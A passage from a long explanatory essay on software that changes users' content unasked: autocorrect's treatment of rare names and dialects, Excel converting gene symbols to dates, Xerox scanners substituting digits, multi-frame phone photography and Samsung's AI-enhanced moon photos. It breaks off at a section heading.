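Such complaints are therefore weak evidence about neural models in particular, because users cannot tell which part of the keyboard failed. An older explanation may still apply. *Autocorrect Explained* (2022) quotes the journalist Ben Lovejoy, who argued that more capable software attempts more corrections and so makes new kinds of mistakes. Ken Kocienda, who created the iPhone's autocorrect, has admitted that it sometimes hinders people.

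### Whose words get corrected

Both kinds of language model favour words that are common in their training text, and spelling dictionaries favour the words their compilers included. This affects people with less common names. Cathal Wogan told the German news agency dpa that phones tend to change his first name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic", according to The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024).

Wogan represents a British campaign, also called I Am Not A Typo, which began in March 2024. Its organisers took the 13,532 names that parents in England and Wales had given to at least three babies in 2021 and tested them against Microsoft's UK English dictionary. The dictionary flagged 5,492 of them (41%), according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. Rarity alone did not explain which names it flagged, since it rejected Esmae, given to 2,328 girls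 in the five years to 2021, but accepted Nigel, given to 36 boys in the same period. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters* (2024) reports a similar share, 42%, for babies born in Northern Ireland in 2022.

These figures are for names rather than children, and since most of the names on such a list are rare, the share of children affected must be considerably smaller. The test also measured red squiggles, not silent replacement. A later survey for the campaign, published by MadTech Mag (2025), also found 41%, but this was the share of UK adults who said software had changed or flagged their own name.

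In December 2025 the campaign persuaded Microsoft to change its UK dictionaries, according to Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*. Microsoft added hundreds of names and made its software better at recognising likely names that are not on any list. When the campaigners repeated their test, Microsoft's programs flagged only 2%, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*. The improvement applies to Microsoft's desktop programs, and the campaign says that many other platforms still fall short.

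Autocorrect's errors with dialect are harder to fix, because no official register lists dialect words. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing software. One participant said that when she typed slang, autocorrect changed it until the message made no sense. Another expected the software to change "fleek", from "on fleek" (perfect), to "flake", and said it "wasn't built for us". Many also valued writing tools for helping them sound professional at work. The group was small and mostly university-educated, so the study shows what such corrections feel like but not how often they happen.

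Larger language models also favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six openly available models on 17,479 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Another AI model translated each tweet into standard English. The researchers split both versions into a beginning and an ending, then measured the probability each model assigned to the standard and dialect endings. After a dialect beginning such as "But I ain't doing no dishes", all six models assigned a higher probability to standard endings on average. The effect was strongest for constructions like "ain't nobody".

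Part of this gap may come from the method, since text written by one language model tends to be easy for others to predict. The results varied more when the researchers asked the models to choose between two endings. After a dialect beginning, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63% of the time. On a separate set of tweets, Gemma-3 matched the dialect in only 43% of cases. The researchers reduced the preference for standard English without retraining the models. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activity on dialect and on standard text, then added that average to the model's activity while it ran. This raised the share of dialect-matching choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. None of the six models is a phone keyboard, and the preference would matter most in software that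 rewrites whole sentences.

Speakers of smaller languages have often had to wait for a keyboard in their language. Mendes reports in *iOS 27 brings new keyboards and typing improvements across multiple languages* that Apple added its own keyboards for Zulu, Xhosa, Afrikaans, Basque, Galician and Guarani only in 2026, with iOS 27, along with several for Indigenous languages of North America such as Cree and Blackfoot. Before that, people who wrote Zulu on Apple's English keyboard had to turn autocorrect off or keep undoing English corrections.

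### Blaming autocorrect

Nearly everyone who receives a text message knows about autocorrect, so senders can blame it for mistakes, whereas few people who bought a pitch-corrected record in the 1990s knew about the tuning. The website Damn You Autocorrect has collected screenshots of autocorrect's mistakes, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, calls the feature's incompetence legendary.

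The recipient of a message with a wrong word can't tell from the text whether the sender misspelled it or autocorrect changed it, because the phone doesn't send the letters the sender tapped. A columnist in the NZ Herald complains that nobody believes people who blame autocorrect, and that a mangled name makes the sender look disrespectful. Senders may also be wrong about the cause, as some iPhone owners were when the keyboard was dropping letters.

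The sender has the last chance to catch a mistake, because the corrected word is on the screen before the message goes. But the change happens just as the writer's attention moves to the next word. The manufacturer chooses the vocabulary, how much more likely a replacement must be than the typed word, and whether correction is on by default. Basoah and colleagues cite research suggesting that people hold the designers and developers of such systems more responsible than the systems themselves. That seems fair when the same mistake keeps happening. Someone who once fails to notice that their phone has changed "Efa" to "Eva" owes Efa an apology. If phones everywhere make the same change, careful friends can prevent some of the errors, but Efa can't change the settings on their phones, and only the companies that maintain the vocabularies can stop the rest.

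## Spreadsheets and scanners that changed data

Someone who receives a garbled text message can ask the sender what it should have said, but this is harder with a published table of data or a scanned contract, which may pass between many people before anyone relies on it. Microsoft's Excel and a range of Xerox office machines altered such records for years, mostly without their users noticing. Neither product used AI in the modern sense. Excel followed a rule about what a date looks like, and the Xerox machines compared small pieces of a page with each other. Like autocorrect, both replaced one value with another without anyone requesting the change, and other people then relied on the result. They are also useful examples because they are simple enough for engineers to explain why each error occurred, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

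### Gene names that became dates

Geneticists refer to each human gene by a short symbol, such as SEPT1 (septin 1) or MARCH1 (membrane associated ring-CH-type finger 1). If someone types or pastes MARCH1 into Excel, or opens a text file that contains it, Excel converts it to a date and displays "1-Mar". Excel does this separately from AutoCorrect and without notifying the user.

After Excel converts a gene's name to a date, the cell no longer contains the name. Excel stores dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so SEPT1 entered in 2016 becomes the number 42614, which Excel displays as "1-Sep". A user who spots the mistake and changes the column's format to text gets 42614, not SEPT1. MARCH1 and a different gene, MARC1, both turn into 1 March, so a reader can't tell from the cell alone which gene the researcher meant.

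Biologists warned in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004 that Excel was converting gene names to dates and numbers. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) measured how common this was in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*. Their program checked 35,175 Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. It counted a column as a gene list if the first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for converted names. The researchers opened every flagged file and found ten false alarms. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. The rate was above 20% in *Nature* and 13.8% in *BMC Bioinformatics*.

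In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected the publicity from that study to have reduced the errors. They screened 166,139 open-access genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 (30.9%) of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, with no downward trend.

*Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research, raising concerns over scientific rigour*, an article by the same researchers in The Conversation, took the rise from about 20% to more than 30% as a sign that the problem was getting worse, but their yearly figures don't support that. The newer program also recognised five-digit numbers such as 42614, which the older one had missed and which made up about 16% of a sample of affected files. Without them the rate would have been roughly 26%, and the wider range of journals probably explains the rest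 of the difference. A more recent but much smaller count, in *Gene Updater*, found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols from June 2022 (34.6%). It used a list of journals already known to have the problem, so it can't show whether the rate has changed.

Few of these errors are likely to overturn a paper's conclusions. Only about 30 of some 44,000 human genes are vulnerable, as the researchers acknowledge in The Conversation. The errors mostly harm people who reuse the tables, such as someone studying the septin genes who finds them missing. Abeysooriya and colleagues see the dates mainly as a symptom, because if a date in a list of genes can get through peer review, less obvious errors probably do too. That is plausible, but their study didn't measure other errors.

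### Renaming the genes

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns the official symbols for human genes, had good reasons not to change them. Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Genenames.org* that a changed symbol can cause confusion and, for a gene linked to a disease, even a wrong diagnosis. But the committee had concluded that advising people to change their Excel settings would never solve the problem. After consulting researchers who worked on the genes, it changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1, MARCH1 to MARCHF1 and MARC1 to MTARC1, and renamed related genes to match.

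The Verge reported in August 2020 that the committee had renamed 27 genes over the previous year or so. Its coordinator, Elspeth Bruford, said the committee had never before rewritten its guidelines to deal with a problem caused by software. Some people asked why it was easier to rename human genes than to change Excel. Bruford suggested that Microsoft had little incentive to alter a feature that many others relied on, because gene lists were a limited use of the program.

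Microsoft has a reasonable case for the default. Most people who type 12/2 want a date they can sort and calculate with, and the company says its settings are meant to suit most users most of the time. But it could have kept the default and still shown a notice or offered an off switch. In 2020 the only protection was to format the cells as text before entering anything. Other spreadsheet makers did change their programs. In 2016 LibreOffice converted gene names and Google Sheets did not, but when Abeysooriya and colleagues tested both for their 2021 paper, LibreOffice had stopped and Google Sheets had started.

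In July 2022, Microsoft began letting Excel users turn off some automatic conversions. *Control data conversions in Excel* (Fifadra, 2022) listed three, including the removal of leading zeros, but support for dates was still to come. Microsoft wrote in a shorter notice that it wasn't changing Excel's defaults. *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) announced the switch for dates in October 2023. The switch has no effect while a macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) is running, and several users complained beneath the announcement that Excel was still converting their data. Microsoft warns in *Set automatic data conversions* that entries with a space or hyphen, such as JAN-1, may still become dates. Another help page, *Stop automatically changing numbers to dates*, continues to tell customers that they can't turn off the conversion of entries like 12/2.

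SEPT1 therefore still becomes a date in any copy of Excel with its original settings. An off switch mainly helps people who already know about the problem, and Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of being the HGNC*, write that many users, working with lists of tens of thousands of genes, did not know the names were being changed. The switch also has to be set on each computer, so a colleague who opens the same text file on another one can lose the names again.

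The new symbols work without a change to Excel's settings, so renaming is probably the better remedy for human genes. But renaming doesn't repair old files, and it hasn't been done for every species. In 104 kinds of organism, Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names that Excel converted to dates. Excel converts other names when it is set to a different language. In a few papers AGO2 had become August, apparently because someone had used Excel in a language such as Spanish, where the month is *agosto*.

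### Scanners that swapped digits

In July 2013 a company scanned a building plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and printed the scan. The plan gave the floor area of each room. In the printout, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, by the computer scientist David Kriesel, describes how he and his colleagues investigated. Text recognition was switched off, so it wasn't the cause. One WorkCentre model made the same errors every time, and another gave different wrong numbers in each of three runs. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85, which somebody noticed because the figures were supposed to be in ascending order.

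Readers of Kriesel's blog suggested that the cause was JBIG2, a format for black-and-white images that stores scanned pages in very small files.

1. The software cuts the page into small patches, often a single character each.
2. It compares each patch with the others. Two printed 8s never scan exactly alike, because of specks and uneven ink, so the software has to tolerate some difference.
3. It groups the patches that are similar enough and stores only one picture for each group.
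4. For every other patch in the group, it records the position on the page and which stored picture to use. When someone opens the file, the viewing program pastes that picture into each position.

Scanning software can store the 300 eights on a page as one picture of an 8 and a list of 300 positions. To do this, it has to ignore small differences, such as specks, between one 8 and another. At 200 dots per inch, the lowest resolution Xerox recommended, a digit in 7-point type is about 14 pixels high and fits in a patch of roughly 140 pixels. A 6 differs from an 8 mainly in the gap at its upper right, which at that size may be only half a dozen pixels. If the software ignores differences that small, it can also group a 6 with the 8s. The file then shows an 8 at that position and keeps no image of the 6.

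JBIG2 also has a lossless method, which stores the difference between each patch and the picture that replaces it so that the viewing program can restore the original. Kriesel thinks Xerox left out this step. He doesn't blame the format, because JBIG2 defines how to store the result and leaves the matching to the manufacturer.

In *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, Kriesel enlarged a page of digits that had already been printed and scanned. Each digit should have had its own small blemishes, but some groups of digits were identical pixel by pixel, which was strong evidence of copying.

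### Clean errors and visible ones

Compression usually damages a picture in a way that people can see. If a digit is too blurred to read as a 6 or an 8, the reader can see the problem and check the paper original. The Xerox machines could replace a 6 with a clear 8 copied from elsewhere on the same page, in the same typeface and size. Sharpening the picture would not have helped, because the software had copied the wrong digit.

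People can catch a clean error only if something else contradicts it. The errors on the building plan contradicted the drawn size of the rooms, and those in the cost table contradicted the order of the figures. An invoice number or a dose of medicine may have nothing beside it to check it against. Kurt Pfeifle, a commenter on Xerox's blog, pointed out that a wrong letter is easier to find than a wrong digit because it doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, although readers may blame the writer's spelling.

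When Excel turns a gene name into a date, anyone who looks at "1-Mar" in the list can see that it is wrong, and sorting the column brings every date to the top. The dates survive because the lists are long and few people look. Ziemann and colleagues found several within the first few lines of a file. Sorting would not reveal that a scanner had changed a 65 to an 85, unless the reader already knew what order the numbers should be in.

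### What Xerox said, and what it conceded

Kriesel told Xerox about the errors on 25 July 2013. The support staff he dealt with had never heard of them, and some reproduced them on their own machines. After a week without a solution, he published his findings in a post that spread around the world.

In Xerox's first public reply, on 6 August, Francis Tse, one of its principal engineers, wrote that the company did not normally see the problem at the factory settings, and recommended a quality level called "higher". He also pointed out that customers who chose the setting with the smallest files, called "normal", saw a warning in the machine's web page that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals".

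The setting's name, "normal", misled customers. According to Kriesel, in *Conference call with Xerox*, somebody at the company with the building plan must have chosen that setting, and many other customers had evidently done the same without understanding the risk. Xerox agreed on the call that the names might be misleading. Rick Dastin, the vice president in charge of its office products, explained in a comment on *Update on Scanning Issue* that the setting was intended for people who stored large numbers of low-quality images for quick reference or sent them over slow connections. He also acknowledged that Xerox had "known about the potential for this issue", since its manuals mentioned it.

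On 7 August Dastin had gone further than Tse, assuring customers that with the factory settings "you will not see a character substitution issue". Two days later Kriesel reproduced the errors at the "higher" setting and 300 dots per inch, a finer resolution than Xerox required. As far as he knew, neither the manuals nor the menus contained a warning about that setting. He sent his test page to Tse before publishing, and Xerox saw the same errors on its own machines. On 11 August Dastin conceded that a software bug could cause character substitutions even in the default and highest-quality modes, though much less often. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old.

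Xerox still said that the problem arose with "stress documents" (Xerox, 2013), meaning pages with small type or stray pixels, or pages scanned several times. Kriesel replied that some of the altered digits had been perfectly readable on paper. The errors affected only scans saved as digital files. Ordinary copying, printing and traditional faxing used other methods.

Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) dates the first fixes to 22 August and the last to 10 October. Kriesel tested the fix beforehand and found it removed the pattern matching entirely. But owners had to install it, and Xerox sold through so many intermediaries that it had no central list of customers to contact. Kriesel suspected that hundreds of thousands of machines were still producing wrong documents after the patches, although nobody had a count. In March 2015 Germany's federal information security office banned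 JBIG2 for archiving.

### How people found the errors, and who paid

Scientists publish their tables, so once biologists knew that Excel was changing their data, anyone with a suitable program could count the errors. Office scans are private, so outsiders had no collection to search, and the discovery depended on one person noticing that a large room on a scanned plan was labelled with a small area. Kriesel then put a page of known digits online for owners to print, scan and compare with the original. Xerox could have run this known-input test at its own default settings in any of the previous eight years.

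Written warnings made little difference to either problem. Biologists had been able to read a published account of Excel's behaviour since 2004. Xerox's warning to customers was one sentence in a manual of about 300 pages, and even Xerox's support staff didn't know about it.

Geneticists did most of the work of dealing with Excel's conversions. They renamed genes, and databases now have to keep the old symbols so that people can connect older papers with newer ones. Xerox went through about two months of urgent engineering and considerable embarrassment, but its customers had to work out which of their old scans they could trust. One commenter on Xerox's blog looked after about 500 of its machines for a large Canadian city, where the department that approved building designs used them to keep its records. Kriesel heard from companies that wanted to repair their archives in secret without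 destroying the evidence they would need to claim compensation.

Many of them may have had no way to repair the errors. Most of the damaged gene tables also listed other information about each gene, such as a database number, from which a reader could recover the name, but Ziemann and colleagues found none in 166 of their 987 affected files. Scans contain no such extra information. On the conference call, Kriesel told Tse that if he disputed a number in a document compressed this way, nobody could prove him wrong, and Tse agreed. Kriesel, who calls his own legal analysis amateurish, concluded that such scans had no legal value. A court might well be more lenient. The software update protected only future scans, so correcting old ones meant finding the original paper, if anyone had kept it.

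## Phone photographs made from many frames

Phones assemble photographs from different moments, much as the Xerox machines assembled a scan from patches that came from different places on the page. When someone presses the shutter button, the phone usually combines several quick exposures, or frames, into one picture, and some may date from before the press. The merged picture is cleaner and more detailed than a single exposure could be, and most people who take one have no reason to know that the merging happens.

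### Why one exposure is not enough

Phone cameras gather little light because their apertures are small. Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues (2016) explain in *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* that the pixels are also small, so each one fills up quickly and then records plain white. Delbracio and colleagues add that a typical phone sensor can distinguish 1,024 levels of brightness, compared with 4,096 to 16,384 for a larger camera.

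Hasinoff and his colleagues at Google had the phone take several short exposures and combine them. A single longer exposure would collect more light, but it would turn bright skies white and blur anything that moved. A single short exposure keeps detail in the sky and avoids the blur, but it leaves the shadows so dark that brightening them also brightens the noise. A bigger lens would make the phone thicker, and a flash changes how the scene looks.

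Suppose a dark corner of a room sends an average of 100 photons to a pixel during each exposure. The count varies randomly between exposures, typically by the square root of the average, which is 10 photons, or 10% of the signal. Over nine exposures the pixel collects about 900 photons, and the typical variation is 30, or 3.3% of the signal. In general, averaging N frames divides random noise by the square root of N, so it takes four frames to halve the noise and 16 to halve it again.

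Averaging frames works perfectly only if nothing moves between them. Hands shake and children run about, so plain averaging rarely works outside the laboratory, as Delbracio and colleagues note. Most of the engineering goes into deciding which parts of each frame the software can safely add.

### One press of the shutter button

Google's HDR+ was one of the first multi-frame systems to reach large numbers of phones. HDR stands for high dynamic range, a wide span between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene. Hasinoff and colleagues describe the system step by step.

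The software first chooses an exposure short enough to protect the bright areas. To do this, it compares the view through the camera with about 4,500 scenes that engineers had adjusted by hand, giving extra weight to faces, and blends the settings of the closest matches. The phone then takes two to eight frames, all with the same exposure. Earlier HDR methods mixed long and short exposures, but Google's engineers found these too hard to line up reliably.

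The software picks the sharpest of the first three frames as the reference, which sets the composition of the photograph. It divides the reference into small tiles and searches every other frame for the best match to each tile. To save time, it searches a shrunken copy of each frame first, then refines the match on larger copies. It can follow a tile that has shifted by up to 169 pixels.

Some tiles still won't match, for example because a hand has moved. The software therefore calculates how much to rely on the reference frame. In simplified form, the calculation is

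A = D² / (D² + T²)

where D is the difference between the two tiles and T is a tolerance based on how much noise the sensor normally produces. The result takes a share A from the reference frame and the rest from the other frame. If the difference is a tenth of the tolerance, A is about 1%, so the software treats the difference as noise and uses nearly all of the other frame. If the difference is ten times the tolerance, A is about 99%, and the software practically ignores the other frame. The actual system makes this calculation separately for the coarse and fine patterns in each tile.

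When a phone merges a burst of frames, a moving hand comes almost entirely from the reference frame, while the wall behind it draws on every frame. The hand ends up noisier than the wall, although Hasinoff and colleagues say people seldom notice. Because the merge never fully excludes the other frames, a faint ghost of the hand's other positions can remain, which is hard to tell from ordinary motion blur. But the picture stays close to a single moment, and the other frames mostly add light.

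The merged result is still a raw image, so the software next fills in the missing colours and adjusts the white balance. It then brightens the shadows relative to the highlights, a step called tone mapping, because a screen can't show the full range of brightness that the burst recorded. Google limited the compression of that range to a factor of eight, since stronger compression made photographs look like cartoons. Only 4% of 26,071 test scenes needed more. Sharpening comes near the end. It makes the light side of an edge slightly lighter and the dark side slightly darker, according to *iPhone XS* (2018), an article by Lux, the company behind the camera app Halide. The edge looks crisper, but the picture contains no more detail. In 2016 the whole process took about four seconds.

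### Photographs of scenes too dark to see

HDR+ worked well in dim rooms but struggled in near-darkness. In November 2018 Google released a night mode called Night Sight. *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light*, by Liba, Murthy and colleagues, describes it as working in light so weak that most people would not want to walk around without a torch. Night Sight takes 6 to 13 frames over one to six seconds.

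In very weak light, taking more frames is not enough, because the electronics add a little noise to every frame and that noise can swamp the signal. Each exposure also has to be longer, which risks blur. Before the user presses the shutter button, the software measures how much the scene and the phone are moving, predicts how much they will move next, and chooses longer exposures when everything is still. It gives the most weight to movement in the centre of the picture and in faces, where people notice blur first.

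In very weak light the human eye loses colour and fine detail, but a camera that gathers enough light does not, so an accurate photograph of a moonlit street can look as if it was taken in daytime. To avoid this in night mode, Liba and colleagues borrowed techniques from painters. The software increases the contrast, lets the deepest shadows go black and surrounds the scene with darkness. Viewers can see details that nobody standing there could have seen, and still understand that it was night. People wanted this kind of picture rather than an exact record of either the light or what the photographer saw.

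### What current phones add

The 2016 system captured its burst after the user pressed the shutter button. Most phones now record continuously while the camera app is open, overwriting the oldest frames, so a photo can use frames captured before the press. Levoy and Kainz (2025), in *Project Indigo*, explain that this lets people capture the moment they wanted when something is moving fast.

Merging can also recover detail. A hand holding a phone trembles, so each frame records the scene from a slightly different position, and software can combine the frames into a picture more detailed than any one of them. Levoy and Kainz stress that this detail is real, unlike detail that a generative model can invent.

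Marc Levoy and Florian Kainz both worked on HDR+ at Google before moving to Adobe. One stated goal of the 2016 HDR+ paper was to make photographs look natural, and the engineers deliberately held back on tone mapping. Nine years later, Levoy and Kainz write that most phones exaggerate tone mapping when a scene has strong contrast, brightening and darkening different regions by different amounts. In an example they adjusted by hand, two people sit indoors in front of a window, and strong tone mapping makes the highlights on a man's jeans as bright as the sunlit grass outside.

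According to Levoy and Kainz, most camera apps also use AI to recognise what is in the picture and treat the parts separately, making faces lighter, skin smoother and skies bluer. The overall result is bright, saturated, smooth and heavily sharpened, and they call it the "smartphone look". They attribute it partly to what customers like, and note that it makes a photograph easier to read on a small screen in bad light. On a large screen the same photograph can look unrealistic.

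Delbracio and colleagues report that manufacturers employ "golden eye" experts to tune colours, and sometimes make the same camera slightly more vivid in phones sold in Asia and South America than in those sold in Europe and North America. Two people could therefore photograph the same sunset with the same model and get different colours, though neither chose a setting.

### How merging became ordinary

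Google built HDR+ to run without anyone choosing it. Hasinoff and colleagues wanted photographers to get better pictures "without knowing the strategy used for capture or image processing". To be safe as the default, the system always had to produce photographs at least as good as conventional ones, and it had to fall back gradually to a conventional photograph when merging failed. These demanding standards explain much of its success, because a mode that ruined one picture in fifty would have needed an off switch that people could find.

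Demand for better phone photographs had been growing since about 2010, when phones gained sharper screens and faster connections. Delbracio and colleagues say people started asking for better quality after seeing their own snapshots alongside professional pictures on sites such as Instagram. Phones had to stay thin, so manufacturers improved the software. Reviews probably added to the pressure, since a reviewer comparing two phones can see a white sky or a grainy shadow but can't tell from a picture how many frames went into it.

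*Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) states that most digital photographs now very likely come from merged bursts. It gives no count, but the claim is plausible if most people take their photographs with phones. By August 2025 such processing was familiar enough for YouTube to cite it in defence of its unrequested changes to creators' videos, telling them the changes were similar to what a modern smartphone does (Digital Camera World, *YouTube admits to applying AI processing*).

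Phone owners can't easily judge what merging changed, because the phone normally saves only the result. Google published several thousand bursts with the finished photographs so that researchers could compare them, but its phones held an owner's burst only temporarily. Even a raw file may not provide a single exposure for comparison. iPhones have been able to save conventional raw photographs since 2015, according to Lux's *Inside Looks*, but these often look bad until someone edits them. Apple's ProRAW, introduced in 2020, looks better because it includes the results of Apple's processing. Adobe's own raw files also contain merged frames.

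### Smooth skin on the iPhone XS

Merging drew wide attention in autumn 2018, when buyers of Apple's new iPhone XS complained that it smoothed their skin in selfies. They suspected a hidden beauty filter, and the affair became known as "beautygate". PetaPixel's *‘Beautygate’* (2018) quotes one owner who posted two pictures and wrote that the camera completely changed her skin tone when it recognised a face.

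Lux, whose staff had tested the phone for a week, replied that there was no such filter. They photographed a lemon, some coarse paper and their own faces, and found the same amount of smoothing in all three. This rough known-input test is good evidence that the phone wasn't singling out faces for smoothing, but it didn't address the complaint about skin tone. Lux said the photos looked soft partly because the phone took faster, noisier frames so that it could merge them, and then removed the noise aggressively. Merging also evened out harsh light, and skin looks textured partly because of the contrast between light and shadow. Selfies were softest because the front camera had a smaller sensor. Lux thought this a sensible compromise for a first version.

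Apple said it was a bug. PetaPixel's *Apple Admits iPhone ‘Beautygate’ is a Camera Bug* (2018) reports the company told The Verge that Smart HDR, its merging feature, sometimes chose the wrong base frame for selfies. A base frame does the same job as Google's reference frame. Apple's bursts mixed long and short exposures, and the software sometimes picked a long one. The front camera had no optical stabilisation, so the long exposure was blurry, which made the finished picture blurry too.

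Apple released the correction on 30 October in iOS 12.1, which chooses a sharper reference frame, according to MacRumors' *iOS 12.1 Addresses Two Major iPhone XS/XR Issues* (2018). Google had published a similar rule two years earlier. AppleInsider compared selfies from before and after the update and found that the beauty-filter look had gone but noise had noticeably increased, especially on the background wall. So Lux was right about noise reduction and faces, but wrong to assume that Apple had intended all the softness.

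Owners noticed the change because they remembered, or still had, an older iPhone. They could not tell from a soft selfie whether Apple had added a beauty filter, increased noise reduction or made a mistake. Lux pointed out that they could turn off Smart HDR in the settings, but even then the new phone recovered more highlights and shadows than the previous model.

### The bride with three poses

In November 2023, the British comedian Tessa Coates posted a photograph of herself trying on a wedding dress in front of two mirrors. She held one arm up and the other down. Her reflection on the left had both arms down, and the one on the right had both hands at her waist. Coates insisted that the picture was neither edited nor a panorama, and took it to an Apple shop in London for an explanation.

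A technician there named Roger told her that an iPhone is "not a camera, it's a computer". According to PetaPixel's *‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Shows Three Versions* (2023), he said the phone had taken a series of images from left to right while she moved, and had made "like an AI decision" to stitch different ones together. He called the result one in a million.

This explanation spread widely, but ordinary merging is too fast to produce the three poses. TechRadar's *Mystery solved* points out that the photograph had a shutter speed of about a hundredth of a second, and that Apple's processing combines nine images almost instantly. Nine such exposures add up to less than a tenth of a second, too short for someone to hold three poses. A merging system like Google's would also fall back on the reference frame wherever the arms had moved, leaving at worst a blur or a ghost. This second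 argument is weaker because Apple doesn't publish its method.

Faruk Korkmaz, a YouTuber who specialises in iPhones, found a better explanation in the file's dimensions. The photograph measured 3,028 by 3,948 pixels, whereas an iPhone 12 normally produces 3,024 by 4,032, according to PetaPixel's *Mystery of ‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Solved* (2023). Korkmaz concluded that the phone had been in panorama mode, which joins images taken in sequence as the photographer turns the camera, so a person can easily move between them. He thought the photographer might have switched to it by accident. The phone labels a panorama only if it is wide enough, which would explain why the shop staff saw no label. Korkmaz then recreated the effect in a bathroom mirror.

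Coates's account conflicts with this, but the evidence for a panorama is strong. The photograph is four pixels wider than an ordinary one from that phone, so cropping an ordinary picture couldn't have produced it. If Korkmaz is right, the photograph shows nothing unusual about default merging, but it does show how readily people, including someone working for Apple, could believe that the default had done this. As with the Xerox scanners, the company's own staff couldn't explain the result, and an outsider worked it out from the file.

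### Cameras that process less

Some photographers want to avoid the standard processing. In August 2024 Lux added a mode called Process Zero to Halide, its iPhone app. Sandofsky (2024) explains in *Process Zero* that the mode takes a single frame and skips Apple's processing system. Photographers can choose the shutter speed, which is impossible when software is combining frames at different speeds, and they get the grain and fine detail that merging often removes. Sandofsky, who co-founded Lux, acknowledges that photographs are noisy in the dark and that someone photographing a sunny window from inside a room has to choose whether to expose for the room or the view. He expects that most iPhone users prefer Apple's version.

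Adobe's free app Project Indigo, released in June 2025, has a similar aim but almost the opposite method. It merges up to 32 frames, more than most phones do. Levoy and Kainz reason that merging more frames leaves less noise to smooth away, which preserves natural textures. They blame the smartphone look on heavy smoothing, sharpening and tone mapping, and use all three sparingly. They also object to the term "zero-process", because a camera has to convert sensor readings into colours before anyone can recognise the scene.

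The developers of the two apps therefore disagree about whether merging itself is the problem. Adobe's argument seems stronger for someone who dislikes plastic-looking skin and glowing shadows, because merging alone causes neither. But Adobe's approach doesn't help a photographer who wants to record one instant or choose the exposure of a single frame. Sandofsky also says that software loses fine detail when it misaligns frames, and merging more frames doesn't remove that risk.

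Halide has since moved somewhat towards processing. PetaPixel's *Halide Mark III Doubles Down on AI-Free iPhone Photography* (2026) reports that Lux promised a new version, Process Zero II, would be "much more subtle" than Apple's camera app. The finished app, which Sandofsky (2026) announced in May in *Halide Mark III*, includes an optional slider for recovering detail in highlights and shadows. Most of these photographers seem happy to use some processing but want to decide how much.

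Few figures show how many people use these apps. The App Store's *Halide Mark III* page lists about 14,000 ratings, while Lux's description there mentions more than 24,000 five-star ratings, perhaps because the store counts each country separately. Many users never leave a rating, so the number of users must be higher, but it is probably a tiny share of iPhone owners. Halide costs about $20 a year, which limits its audience. Indigo is free, but Levoy (2026), in *An AI playground for the Project Indigo camera app*, gives no total, only that Adobe was offering experimental AI editing tools to a few percent of its users. Engadget's *Halide Mark III adds a built-in editor to the popular camera app* notes that Lux's other co-founder, Sebastiaan de With, left in January 2026 to join Apple.

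## Phone zoom that generates missing detail

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested whether Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra could photograph craters on the moon. The phone could zoom in up to 100 times, and Samsung used moon pictures to promote it. *A Noise Free Moon* (Treccani, 2024) describes an advertisement that showed a sharp, detailed moon with the words "epic nights are coming".

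### The Samsung moon test

ibreakphotos ran a known-input test, and PhoneArena's *Concluded* lists the steps. They downloaded a high-resolution picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it until the surface was barely recognisable. They displayed it on a computer, turned off the lights, went to the other end of the room and photographed the screen. The phone produced a sharp moon with craters that the picture on the screen did not contain.

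PhoneArena's reviewer repeated the test and at first thought the accusation was false. At 20x zoom, the phone's photo of the moon looked worse than the blurred image. Then the reviewer backed into the hallway and tried again at about 50x, and the craters appeared.

ibreakphotos also put two blurred moons on the screen, one full and one half. The phone sharpened the full moon and left the half moon blurred, according to HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* In another variation, which a reader describes beneath Hackaday's *AI and Savvy Marketing Create Dubious Moon Photos* (2023), the phone added lunar texture to a plain grey square on the moon but none to a grey square on the sky.

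Samsung denied pasting in a stored picture. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* quotes its statement that the camera "does not apply any image overlaying". A day later Samsung (2023) published a longer explanation. A camera feature called Scene Optimizer uses an AI model to recognise the moon and locate it in the frame. The phone adjusts the brightness, which darkens the sky around the moon, and merges more than ten frames taken at 25x or higher. That threshold probably explains why PhoneArena's reviewer saw no effect at 20x. Finally, another AI model, the "detail enhancement engine", removes the remaining noise and sharpens the details. Samsung did not explain where those details come from. Owners can switch off Scene Optimizer in the camera settings.

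9to5Google's *Samsung's moon photos aren't completely fake* points out that Samsung had described the same engine in a blog post the year before. Like the warning in Xerox's manual, the description reached few of the people affected.

### What the moon test proves

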